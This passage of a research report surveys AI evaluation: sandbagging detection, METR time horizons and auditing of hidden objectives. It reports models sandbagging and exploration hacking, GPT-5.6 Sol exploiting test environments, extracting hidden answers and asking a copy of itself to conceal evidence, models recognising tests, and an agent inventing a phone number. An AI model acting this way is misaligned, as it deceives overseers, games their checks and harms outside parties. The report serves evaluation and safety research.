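| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking exercises only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, with odd verbal habits | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless, a small model padded to look large | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it was confident that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. Even its correct verdict on Oak rested partly on a mistake, because it most strongly suspected Oak of sandbagging on a reasoning task where Oak was not doing so. The scoring rules probably encouraged the team to exaggerate its estimates, but its ranking of the models was also poor.

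Cedar made the same mistakes as a real weaker model, so its transcripts contained nothing suspicious. Different prompts improved Cedar's scores less than they improved Yew's. The team suspected Yew because it thought Yew was a large model and expected a model of that size to be more capable. Yew was actually a copy of the small reference model the team had for comparison. In an earlier practice game with simpler models, the team had identified one of two sandbaggers from its transcripts and accused no harmless model.

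Probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, pointed to Cedar. But they also reacted to harmless double negatives, so the team didn't rely on them. After the game, the researchers tried adding random noise to the weights, which can disrupt sandbagging before it destroys the hidden ability. At the best noise level, scores rose by an average of about 9% on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 4% where it wasn't. The difference was too inconsistent to identify sandbaggers reliably.

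Asking the model whether it is sandbagging is not reliable either. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked several models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. The ordinary Llama-3.3-70B falsely answered yes to three, including one about sandbagging on hacking exercises, so the same confession from Oak would have been weak evidence. Three other open models answered all 11 correctly.

Training worked much better. For each task, the team fine-tuned the model repeatedly on one correct solution from a stronger model. The team caught Cedar because its scores rose sharply. It missed Oak because it ran out of time to train any model on the hacking exercises. Later analysis showed that training on one demonstration would have raised Oak's score on those exercises by about 35 points. Training Oak on other tasks had no such effect, because it was sandbagging only on the hacking exercises. Testers who suspect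 selective sandbagging therefore need a demonstration for every kind of task that matters.

Removing sandbagging was easier than detecting it. Training on the right task fully recovered both models' hidden abilities, but it also raised harmless models' scores, by ten points for Baobab on a set of difficult science questions. A developer that only wants to know how capable a model is can train it and use the higher score, but would need better evidence to conclude that the model had been hiding something. The exercise had only ten models across the two games and one detecting team, which is too few to give reliable error rates for either purpose.

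### Recovering an ability or teaching one

Training on the demonstration raised Oak's score by about 35 points, but the password raised it by only 13, so the training must have done more than undo the sandbagging. In tic-tac-toe, for example, most models scored close to 100% after training on one successful game, because their opponent always played the same way and they could repeat the winning moves. Their improvement was therefore not proof of a hidden ability.

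Fine-tuning changes the model's weights to make the demonstrated answers more likely. The examples may show the model which of its existing skills to use, or they may contain information it lacked. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that knowing the training method isn't enough to tell which has happened. Good demonstrations can teach new behaviour, and reinforcement learning may only strengthen behaviour the model already has.

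One way to separate the two is to measure how much the model had to learn from the examples. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, do this with prediction errors. Before the model trains on each example, they record its loss on the correct answer. They then subtract the finished model's average loss on new examples and add up the differences:

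EDL = Σ (loss on example *i* before training on it − finished model's average loss on new examples)

Excess description length (EDL) is measured in bits. Suppose a model starts out guessing on four-option questions, with a loss of 2 bits per answer, and training lowers its loss to 0.2 bits. If the loss drops to that level after five examples, the EDL is about 5 × 1.8 = 9 bits. If it falls steadily over 500 examples, the average excess is 0.9 bits and the EDL is about 450 bits. The final score is the same in both cases, but the model that needed only five examples probably had the ability already.

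A few bits can be enough to recover an ability because the model may only need to find out what the tester wants. If asked "What is 2 + 2?", it could reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One example shows which kind of answer is right, and the model can then apply arithmetic it already knows. When training teaches a new skill with many parts, examples help little until the model has seen most of the parts. Donoway and colleagues therefore expect the information gained per example to fall steadily when training recovers an ability, and to rise for a while when it teaches a new one.

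*Bits That Count* (2026) reports experiments that support this on ordinary skills such as arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. When the researchers first taught a model a related skill, it needed roughly 10 to 100 times less information to learn the task. When they shuffled the answers, EDL fell almost to zero, as it should if it measures real learning. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern by limiting how much of the model could change. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one.

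These measures are useful but not decisive. A model may learn the required answer format very quickly, which can look like recovering a hidden skill. EDL also depends on the training method, and good results on ordinary skills don't show that it works on an ability a model is deliberately hiding. Testers can at least give the same training to a comparison model that they know isn't sandbagging. If the comparison model improves just as much, the tested model's gain is poor evidence of sandbagging.

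Someone who can fine-tune a model with the same examples gets a dangerous ability whether the examples revealed it or taught it, so a developer that publishes the weights should count both kinds. If users can only send prompts, a score that depended on thousands of expert demonstrations may greatly overstate what those users could do. An ability unlocked by a single demonstration is more worrying in that case, because a good prompt might unlock it too.

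### Concealment that nobody planted

A model that learned to sandbag by itself might be easier or harder to deal with than these. Taylor and colleagues trained their sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model, so the models did not have to reason about when or how to underperform. If a model had to work this out for itself, its plan might be visible in its chain of thought. The detecting team's failure may therefore make today's models seem harder to catch than they are, but it is a fair warning about a developer that deliberately trains a model to fool outside testers.

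Fine-tuning may work less well against real sandbagging than it did in these experiments. Greenblatt and colleagues note that a password lock can be a simple switch, and that specially training their models to do the hidden task well may have made the ability easier to recover. They also trained very small models on an artificial task to test whether the timing of the locking mattered. Models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. That was still fairly few examples, but these models were far simpler than a frontier model with its own reasons to sandbag.

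Such a model might also resist the training meant to expose it. Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model actually does, so it depends on the model trying a variety of things, which is called exploration. Suppose a model gives a good answer once in 10,000 attempts and makes 16 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks. There would be only one or two good answers to reward. Researchers call it exploration hacking when a model avoids good answers on purpose to influence what it learns.

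In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to hide their abilities on biology questions and AI research tasks. On one programming test, a model passed about 65% of the checks normally but 20% when there was a sign of a safety evaluation. Reinforcement learning failed to recover the ability in models strongly trained to hide it, but worked on those trained less strongly and on most models that were only instructed to underperform. A model's failure to improve during training is therefore poor evidence that it lacks an ability, unless the tester has reason to think it was performing as well as it could.

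Fine-tuning on good demonstrations avoids the problem because the model doesn't have to find the answers itself. It restored performance in biology in ten training steps and in programming in about 100. Another AI model could also tell the sandbagging models from honest but weaker ones by reading their answers. Jang and colleagues expected both results, since narrow training had produced the behaviour and the models reasoned openly about underperforming.

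They also looked for signs of exploration hacking in frontier models that had not been trained to do it. Some models reasoned explicitly about holding back when they had enough information about their training, and did so more often when they found that information in their environment than when the prompt stated it. The models could reason this way but mostly lacked the tendency to act on it. This is somewhat reassuring about the models tested, but that tendency can change from one model to the next.

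Good demonstrations will be hardest to get for the abilities that most need testing, especially any that exceed human skill. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026) tested whether flawed supervision could recover hidden abilities in mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming. It did so reliably when the researchers combined fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations* notes that the tasks were short, whereas a long research or programming project would give a model many more chances to slip in subtle errors. The method also works only if the model can't tell training from deployment. Otherwise, the model could do its best during training and go back to sandbagging afterwards.

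## Pre-release test reports: models that recognise or exploit the test

Testers of a new frontier model have no known answer to check their results against, unlike researchers who have hidden a capability in a model themselves. Some models also cheat, which makes their scores hard to interpret, or recognise that they are being tested, which makes their good behaviour hard to trust. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised both problems in the summer of 2026, and METR's report on it shows how much a result can depend on how the tester handles cheating.

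### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR summarises a model's ability as a 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. METR describes the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. For the rest, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

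The model makes six separate runs at each task. METR then fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β controls how steeply the curve falls. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half.

The results behind this curve vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model may therefore be reliable at some dangerous tasks that take people longer than its horizon.

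METR also has to decide which successes count. It uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, some staff look for them by hand, and several people review the results. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but cheating that nobody notices still counts as success.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating

OpenAI gave METR remote access to the final checkpoint of Sol and to a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. METR could read the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also provided updated answers to a risk questionnaire and a guide to running the model in Codex, its coding scaffold. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the report. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

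METR (2026) defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task prohibits, to get a better score without solving the task as intended. In one task, Sol included exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests that would determine its score. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold.

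Sol also overstepped in ordinary work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a simulation in which OpenAI gave Sol real coding tasks from its employees. In about one in 400 tasks, the model did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. GPT-5.5 did this far less often.

METR calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways, using the same set of runs:

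| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none published |

At 40 hours a week, the estimates range from less than two working days to nearly seven weeks.

### Why one set of runs gave three answers

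The horizon depends on where the fitted curve crosses 50%. That point falls within the range of tasks attempted if the model fails most of the longest ones, but if it succeeds at most of them, METR has to extrapolate beyond the data.

Suppose a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks, and the longest tasks in the test take people 16 hours. The curve that passes through both scores gives these horizons:

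| Score on the 16-hour tasks | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 40% | 8.5 hours |
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 60% | 50 hours |
| 65% | 150 hours |
| 70% | 1,250 hours |

If the tester changes a quarter of the 16-hour runs from failures to successes, the score on those runs rises from 40% to 65% and the horizon grows nearly eighteenfold. Raising the score another five points, to 70%, multiplies the horizon by about eight again. The horizon grows this fast because the curve gets flatter as the score rises, so it falls to 50% at a much longer task length. Something like this probably happened with Sol, because a small number of long tasks largely determine where the curve crosses 50%.

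Each way of scoring the runs also measures something different. Counting cheating as failure measures how often Sol solved the tasks honestly. But a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so this rule can understate the model's ability. Of the three estimates, 11.3 hours is the closest to a lower bound, but even that is uncertain because the interval goes down to five hours.

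Counting cheating as success credits Sol with work it did not do. Finding the answer in hidden source code takes skill, which may be worrying for cybersecurity, but it does not show that the model could have done weeks of software engineering.

Leaving out the runs in which Sol cheated removed all the data for several long tasks that would have been especially informative. With so little data left to fit the end of the curve, the upper limit of the interval rose to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. If Sol cheated mostly on tasks it couldn't otherwise solve, leaving out those runs also removed likely failures and pushed the estimate up.

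METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It could repair the faulty environments, forbid the shortcuts more clearly and rerun the affected tasks, but that would take time, and a capable model might find new shortcuts. METR also thinks the wording of instructions and scaffold prompts can affect how often models cheat, so a new cheating rate might reflect the rewritten instructions as much as the model.

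METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied mainly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Neither suggested that Sol was far ahead of existing models. This was reasonable, but a trend is weak evidence against a sudden jump, and outsiders could not check scores that OpenAI had shared only with METR.

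The problem was smaller with an earlier model, GPT-5.4. Smith reports in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* that its horizon was 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours when cheating counted as success. The ratio is about 2.3, compared with at least 24 for Sol. Sol did not necessarily cheat ten times as often, because the same number of disputed runs affects the horizon much more once a model is close to the limit of the tasks.

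### When the tasks run out

A model can reach that limit without cheating. In May 2026 METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. It also added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. "At least" refers to this measurement limit and is not a statistical lower bound, since the interval extends down to 8.5 hours.

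The test had few tasks that Mythos Preview was likely to fail. In January, METR (2026) had enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. These 31 tasks provide most of the information about a model with a horizon of 16 hours. They are probably not independent pieces of evidence, because the full set comes from only about 80 families of related tasks, as METR (2026) explained in March.

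This makes it hard to compare strong models or to apply a threshold. Sol's standard estimate of 11.3 hours is lower than Mythos Preview's, but the intervals overlap too much to tell which model was more capable. If a developer had required stronger safeguards at a horizon of 40 hours, METR's result for Mythos Preview could not have shown whether the model had reached that threshold.

Uncertainty about how long the tasks take people adds to the problem. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so METR's measurements are better evidence about the pace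 of progress than about whether a particular model has crossed a fixed threshold. ErnestScribbler notes that the estimated pace could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people.

Equal increases in the horizon may not represent equal increases in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming a simple relationship between how long a task takes people and how hard it is for AI. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

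### METR's harder tasks

In November 2026, METR published results from a new set of tasks, some of which it estimated would take people far longer than any in the original set. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models were quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research and becoming harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months.

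The new tasks raised the ceiling, but models may soon reach it, because at that pace the length would grow tenfold in about a year. Timing people on the longest tasks is also expensive, since three professionals attempting one 100-hour task would use 300 hours of skilled work. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates, as Faisal points out, so METR can now measure stronger models but with less certainty.

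METR also added a few tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal reports that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. With so few tasks of this kind, METR can't yet forecast how quickly models will improve at them.

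This gap matters for tests of automated AI research. A model that can write and optimise code may still choose poor experiments, so a time horizon based on checkable tasks could overstate how much research it can do alone. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such estimates with internal data from two developers. At an 80% success rate, models could handle real tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer. The exact ratios are doubtful, because Naam inferred those estimates from an index of general capability, not from METR's own tests of the same models, and some of the employees' tasks may have been impossible. But OpenAI also reported that its models did worse on real assignments than on METR's original tasks.

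Time horizons can also understate what a model can do when the goal is very clear. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by a member of METR's staff, gives examples from early 2026 of agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, work that would take a person weeks or months. It argues that the results, though imperfect, were better than the agents' measured horizons had suggested. Some dangerous work, such as developing an exploit, also has a clear goal and quick feedback, so the employees' data is not a good reason to discount a long horizon for that kind of work.

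### How testers detect evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness lowers a capability score only if the model deliberately underperforms. Propensity tests are more vulnerable, because a model may behave well only when it thinks someone is checking. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that propensity also becomes more important as models reach the top of capability tests.

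The simplest way to detect test awareness is to read the chain of thought and count how often the model mentions that it might be in a test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model mentioned this in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit in 2025. The count depends on the scenarios as well as the model, so testers can't directly compare rates from different sets of tests. The count also misses any recognition that the model doesn't write down.

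Another method is to ask models whether a transcript comes from a test or real use, as Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) did in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline. However, as *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out, a question such as "Does this look like a test?" itself suggests a test. The answers show whether a model can tell the difference when asked, but not how often it considers the question unprompted.

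Researchers can avoid asking the model whether it recognises a test by training a probe to distinguish tests from real use based on the model's internal activity. They can then apply the probe to new conversations, even if the model never mentions a test. But the probe may detect something else that differs between the test and real-use examples, such as formal wording, as happened with the deception probes in AISI's auditing exercise, which reacted to double negatives. A model can also represent a prompt as artificial without changing its behaviour.

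Researchers have to change a model's awareness of being tested to find out whether it affects behaviour. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 through steering, suppressing a direction in the model's internal activity associated with tests as opposed to ordinary conversation. The model mentioned tests less often, and its misaligned behaviour increased moderately, according to the system card passage quoted by Ivanov, a writer on AI safety. This suggests that the ordinary tests had made the model look somewhat better behaved than it would be when it did not suspect a test. Steering can have side effects, though, so the increase is not a precise measure of that difference.

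Researchers can also edit a model's written reasoning. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo Research's Marius Hobbhahn reports that covert misbehaviour increased when researchers removed thoughts in which a model recognised a test, and decreased when they inserted thoughts about testing into reasoning that had none. The effect was clear but partial, and Hobbhahn suggests that models may weigh several considerations at once, or that some awareness may remain after the visible thoughts are removed.

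### What Apollo found in successive models

According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, Apollo found in August 2025 that GPT-5 regularly reasoned about the purpose of evaluations. The next month, it found strong evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, along with evidence of sandbagging. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* adds that GPT-5 was deceptive less often than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, but still sometimes gave auditors false measurements or broke explicit promises not to use forbidden tools.

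Apollo also worked with OpenAI on a training method to reduce scheming. The method cut o3's rate of covert actions in their tests from 13% to 0.4%. However, the researchers found that models' growing ability to recognise the tests made this result harder to interpret, so some of the improvement may disappear in real use.

By February 2026, this problem had stopped Apollo from reaching a conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6. In preliminary tests, it found no extreme misalignment, but the model often said it might be in a test. Apollo thought it could learn little more about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, and declined to give a formal assessment. In May, it reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had observed.

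Sol seemed to reverse the trend, mentioning that it was in a test far less often than GPT-5.5 did, according to Transformer. But OpenAI cautioned in the system card that fewer mentions could mean either less awareness of being tested or less willingness to reveal it. Apollo found no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models Apollo compared it with.

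### Why fewer mentions of testing are ambiguous

The rate at which a model mentions a test is the product of two things that the tester can't observe separately:

stated awareness = share of tests the model recognises × share of those in which it says so

Suppose an older model recognises 50% of tests and says so in 80% of those cases, so it states awareness in 40% of all tests. A newer model states awareness in only 10%. It might recognise 12.5% of tests and say so in 80% of those cases, or it might recognise 80% and say so in only 12.5% of them. Its test results would be much more trustworthy than the older model's in the first case, and much less trustworthy in the second.

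A model might mention tests less often without trying to deceive anyone. It may reason more briefly, or treat the possibility of a test as too obvious to write down. Developers could also cause the drop by penalising such thoughts during training, which would teach the model not to express them, though it might still recognise tests. METR therefore credits OpenAI for not training against the chain of thought.

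Probes and steering can help distinguish these explanations. If mentions of testing fall but a probe still detects recognition just as often, the model has more likely stopped mentioning tests than stopped recognising them. If suppressing the internal signal of recognition makes the model behave worse, the tester has reason to distrust the model's clean results. Outside testers can do this only if they can inspect and modify the model's internals. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that models' awareness of being tested increasingly affects tests that rely only on what a model writes.

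### Whether open reasoning makes tests more trustworthy

Testers can partly correct their results when a model openly discusses the test. If a model misbehaves in 1% of all runs, but mentions a test in 60% of them and never misbehaves in those, its rate in the other 40% is 2.5%, which is a better starting point for predicting real behaviour. The correction is only partial because the scenarios that arouse suspicion may also be the most tempting ones, and the model may have recognised the test in some of the other runs without saying so. But the tester can see which scenarios the model identified as tests and make them more realistic. If the model had never mentioned the test, the tester might have reported 1% without noticing the problem.

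METR made a similar argument about Sol's misconduct. OpenAI had shared incidents in which Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and METR had seen some overt misconduct itself. METR took these incidents as a reassuring sign that OpenAI would also catch more serious problems, such as systematic attempts to gain power. The argument has some force because a developer that monitors its models widely and reports embarrassing results is more likely to notice a dangerous model. METR made the argument before OpenAI disclosed in July that Sol had been involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

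But catching obvious misconduct is weak evidence that a developer would catch careful misconduct. Testers learn only about the incidents someone detected, so they can't work out from those incidents what share they missed. Some of Sol's behaviour was also less clumsy than its cheating. In some incidents, it tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment, and METR observed it reasoning about the test environment.

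METR accepts that its reassurance may not last. It says it could become more worried if future models show much less bad behaviour, because they may have learned to avoid detection. This position is more reasonable if it depends on why the behaviour improved. Otherwise it could seem impossible to refute, because both good and bad behaviour would count as grounds for concern. If a developer changed its training to reward honest work, and then found less cheating even when it suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, it would have good evidence of progress. The same fall in cheating would be much weaker evidence if it happened just as models became better at recognising tests.

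Apollo's July 2026 research on reward-seeking gives some reason to take the less reassuring explanation seriously. Visible misbehaviour was falling in frontier models, and Apollo asked whether they were becoming aligned or just better at doing whatever they believed their grader would reward. It found that the reinforcement learning that developers use on their commercial models increased reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model would have a reason to work out how testers will score it, and might cheat when it expects cheating to score better and behave well when it expects good behaviour to score better.

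Open reasoning makes tests of models like Sol more useful, and the cheating METR found is still solid evidence of a bad tendency. A clean result is much weaker evidence when the model often recognises tests, especially if its awareness has become harder to detect. METR thinks an ordinary pre-release evaluation can't establish whether further training has made a model better behaved or only better at evading the monitors. An outside tester would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to find out.

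## Blind searches and incidents: behaviour nobody had written a test for

Access to a developer's internal systems can help an outside tester check whether a known problem has gone away or only become harder to see, but the tester still has to know what to look for. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both discovered that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests meant to measure something else.

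### What a fixed list of tests leaves out

The writer of an automatic test has to choose a situation, decide which behaviour to count and write a rule for counting it. A model may behave dangerously only in situations that nobody has set up. It may also do something dangerous during a test of something else, without affecting the score. Repeating the tests reduces the role of chance but solves neither problem. In Bova and colleagues' model of testing, the tests' total sensitivity to such a behaviour is zero, so they will always miss it, however often the tester runs them.

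Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, trace part of the problem to the tasks used in benchmarks. These tasks have to be precise enough for a computer to grade, which also makes it easy for developers to train models on similar ones, so scores can be too high. Scores can also be too low if a model fails because of an incidental obstacle, such as a website's bot check.

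ExploitGym, the cybersecurity test behind the Hugging Face incident, shows that a score may reveal little about what a model did. In the test, a model must turn a particular software flaw into a working attack and capture a secret string, called a flag, as proof. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's tests worked out how to generate the flags without carrying out the attacks. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents could have got full marks by submitting those flags, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how they had obtained them. Anyone who saw only the scores would have concluded that the models were excellent at the assigned attacks, and would not have learnt about the real attack on an outside company.

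OpenAI has since written a test that measures how often a model compromises computer systems outside its assigned task. Developers can keep adding tests like this, but somebody first has to discover each new behaviour some other way.

### The 2025 auditing game

Researchers can measure how well people find unknown problems by planting one in a model and not telling the searchers what it is. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a version of Claude the hidden aim of getting high scores from reward models, the AI models that grade answers during training, even when its answers were not what users wanted.

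They first taught the model about 52 invented flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, whatever the dish, or for variable names in a style Python programmers don't normally use. They then trained the model to exploit the flaws and to hide its aim when asked about it.

Four teams investigated the model over a few days. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that the three teams with the model's weights and samples of its training data all found the aim. The fourth team could only query the model through an API, the interface that ordinary software developers use, and did not find the aim despite extensive efforts.

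One successful method was to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own answer. The model had been trained to hide its aim only when speaking as the assistant, so the user messages it wrote sometimes revealed it. Researchers also used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. Some features linked to the hidden aim became active even when the question was harmless.

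The samples of training data may have mattered most. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says that success relied heavily on them. But the three winning teams also had the weights, so the game can't show how much each kind of access contributed. With only four teams, even the overall advantage of greater access is uncertain. If access had made no difference, there would still have been a one in four chance that the one team that failed was the team with the least access.

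The teams also had advantages that testers of a new model lack. They knew there was something to find, and the training data included documents that described the invented flaws. Such documents are unlikely to exist for behaviour that a model picks up by accident.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) planted the same aim in Llama-3.3-70B. Their model also exploited five of the invented flaws they had not trained it to exploit, which suggests that it had learnt a general aim and not just a set of habits. Making the original model write the user's message had revealed relevant information in 1.2% of samples, and asking it to continue a third-person description of the assistant had done so in 11.4%, but neither method revealed the aim in the new model.

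The replication used 100 samples for each method, so a method whose true rate was still 1.2% would have had a 30% chance of finding nothing. Only the fall from 11.4% is therefore clear evidence that concealment had improved. Still, a method that had worked well on one model failed on a close imitation of it, so a tester who relies on a single method may learn little from its failure.

### Automated auditors

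People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh every time. Researchers can therefore measure how often a method succeeds. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published by Anthropic researchers in July 2025, describes three such agents. One could chat with a model, search its training data and inspect its internals. It found the hidden aim from Marks and colleagues' game in 13% of runs. It tended to fix on an early hypothesis, and the success rate rose to 42% when the researchers ran many copies and pooled their findings. These rates may overstate how well the agent works, since the researchers had also used the game to develop it.

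Another agent held hundreds of conversations with a model and looked for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to go through the many transcripts it produced. A reader of the post pointed out that the agents had missed two of the more dangerous behaviours: sandbagging on research, and writing code that passed particular tests without solving the problem. Both could distort a test of dangerous capabilities.

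A larger study found wide variation between models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama-3.3-70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58% with its best tool, which used a second model to write many plain-text passages for the target model to continue outside the usual chat format.

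The result depended greatly on how the researchers had planted and concealed the behaviour. Across all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Models that had learnt the behaviour from documents describing it were easier to audit than those that had learnt it from examples. Nobody knows which group a real frontier model would resemble.

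Even these rates are generous in one respect, because the investigator could make ten guesses and succeeded if any was right, whereas someone running a real audit would have to check all ten. But the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, and it stopped after writing 25,000 tokens. A stronger model with a larger budget would probably find more, so an auditor can have an elicitation gap too.

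The investigator often had the evidence it needed but failed to interpret it. In one case, the model being investigated faked solutions to impossible coding problems, and one tool surfaced features related to competitive programming. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code but never tested for faked solutions.

Some tools made the search worse. Petri, an automated probing program, expands a set of starting instructions into long conversations with a model. Sheshadri and colleagues used its default instructions, which mostly concern opportunities for serious sabotage. The investigator found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs without Petri's summaries, but in only 37 with them, because it asked fewer questions of its own and often followed Petri's leads instead. An apparently open-ended search can therefore miss behaviour that its starting instructions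 don't cover.

### Evidence lost in the averages

In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic performs before releasing a model (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. They did not train the saboteurs to hide.

An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. Its summary reports and average scores exposed only one saboteur. A researcher then opened the transcripts with the most worrying scores and correctly classified all five models within two hours.

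The automated auditor had usually flagged sabotage correctly in individual transcripts, but the evidence disappeared when it combined them. If 20 out of 2,100 transcripts score ten for sabotage and the rest average two, the overall average is 2.08, almost the same as a harmless model's. A person who reads the 20 highest-scoring transcripts would see sabotage in every one.

This was a single game with one human auditor. It was unusually hard in some ways, because the two harmless models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. If they had behaved as well as the released Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average scores would have exposed all three saboteurs. But the game was easy in a more important way, because the sabotage was overt. The transcripts in AISI's sandbagging exercise contained nothing suspicious, and reading them led a team to accuse harmless models.

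### Long tasks in the real world

Kapoor and colleagues recommend using "open-world evaluations" alongside ordinary benchmarks. In these, a tester gives an agent one or a few long tasks in a real setting, helps it past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and reads the records closely. They tried this by asking Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store.

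The agent built and submitted the app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times, but only once because of a mistake by the agent, when it lost track of some login details. The experiment cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on building and submitting the app and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had replied.

A test that recorded only the outcome would have counted this as a success. When the researchers read the logs, they found that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's review form, although it had asked for help with the missing login details. It had also started delegating the status checks to other agents without being told to, which helped cut its running costs from $35 an hour to $3.

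Kapoor and colleagues argue that such experiments give early warning of what agents can do under favourable conditions, before they can do it reliably or cheaply. But one success is weak evidence of how often the agent would succeed, and a few runs aren't enough to rank two models fairly. Testers also need to record every time a person steps in.

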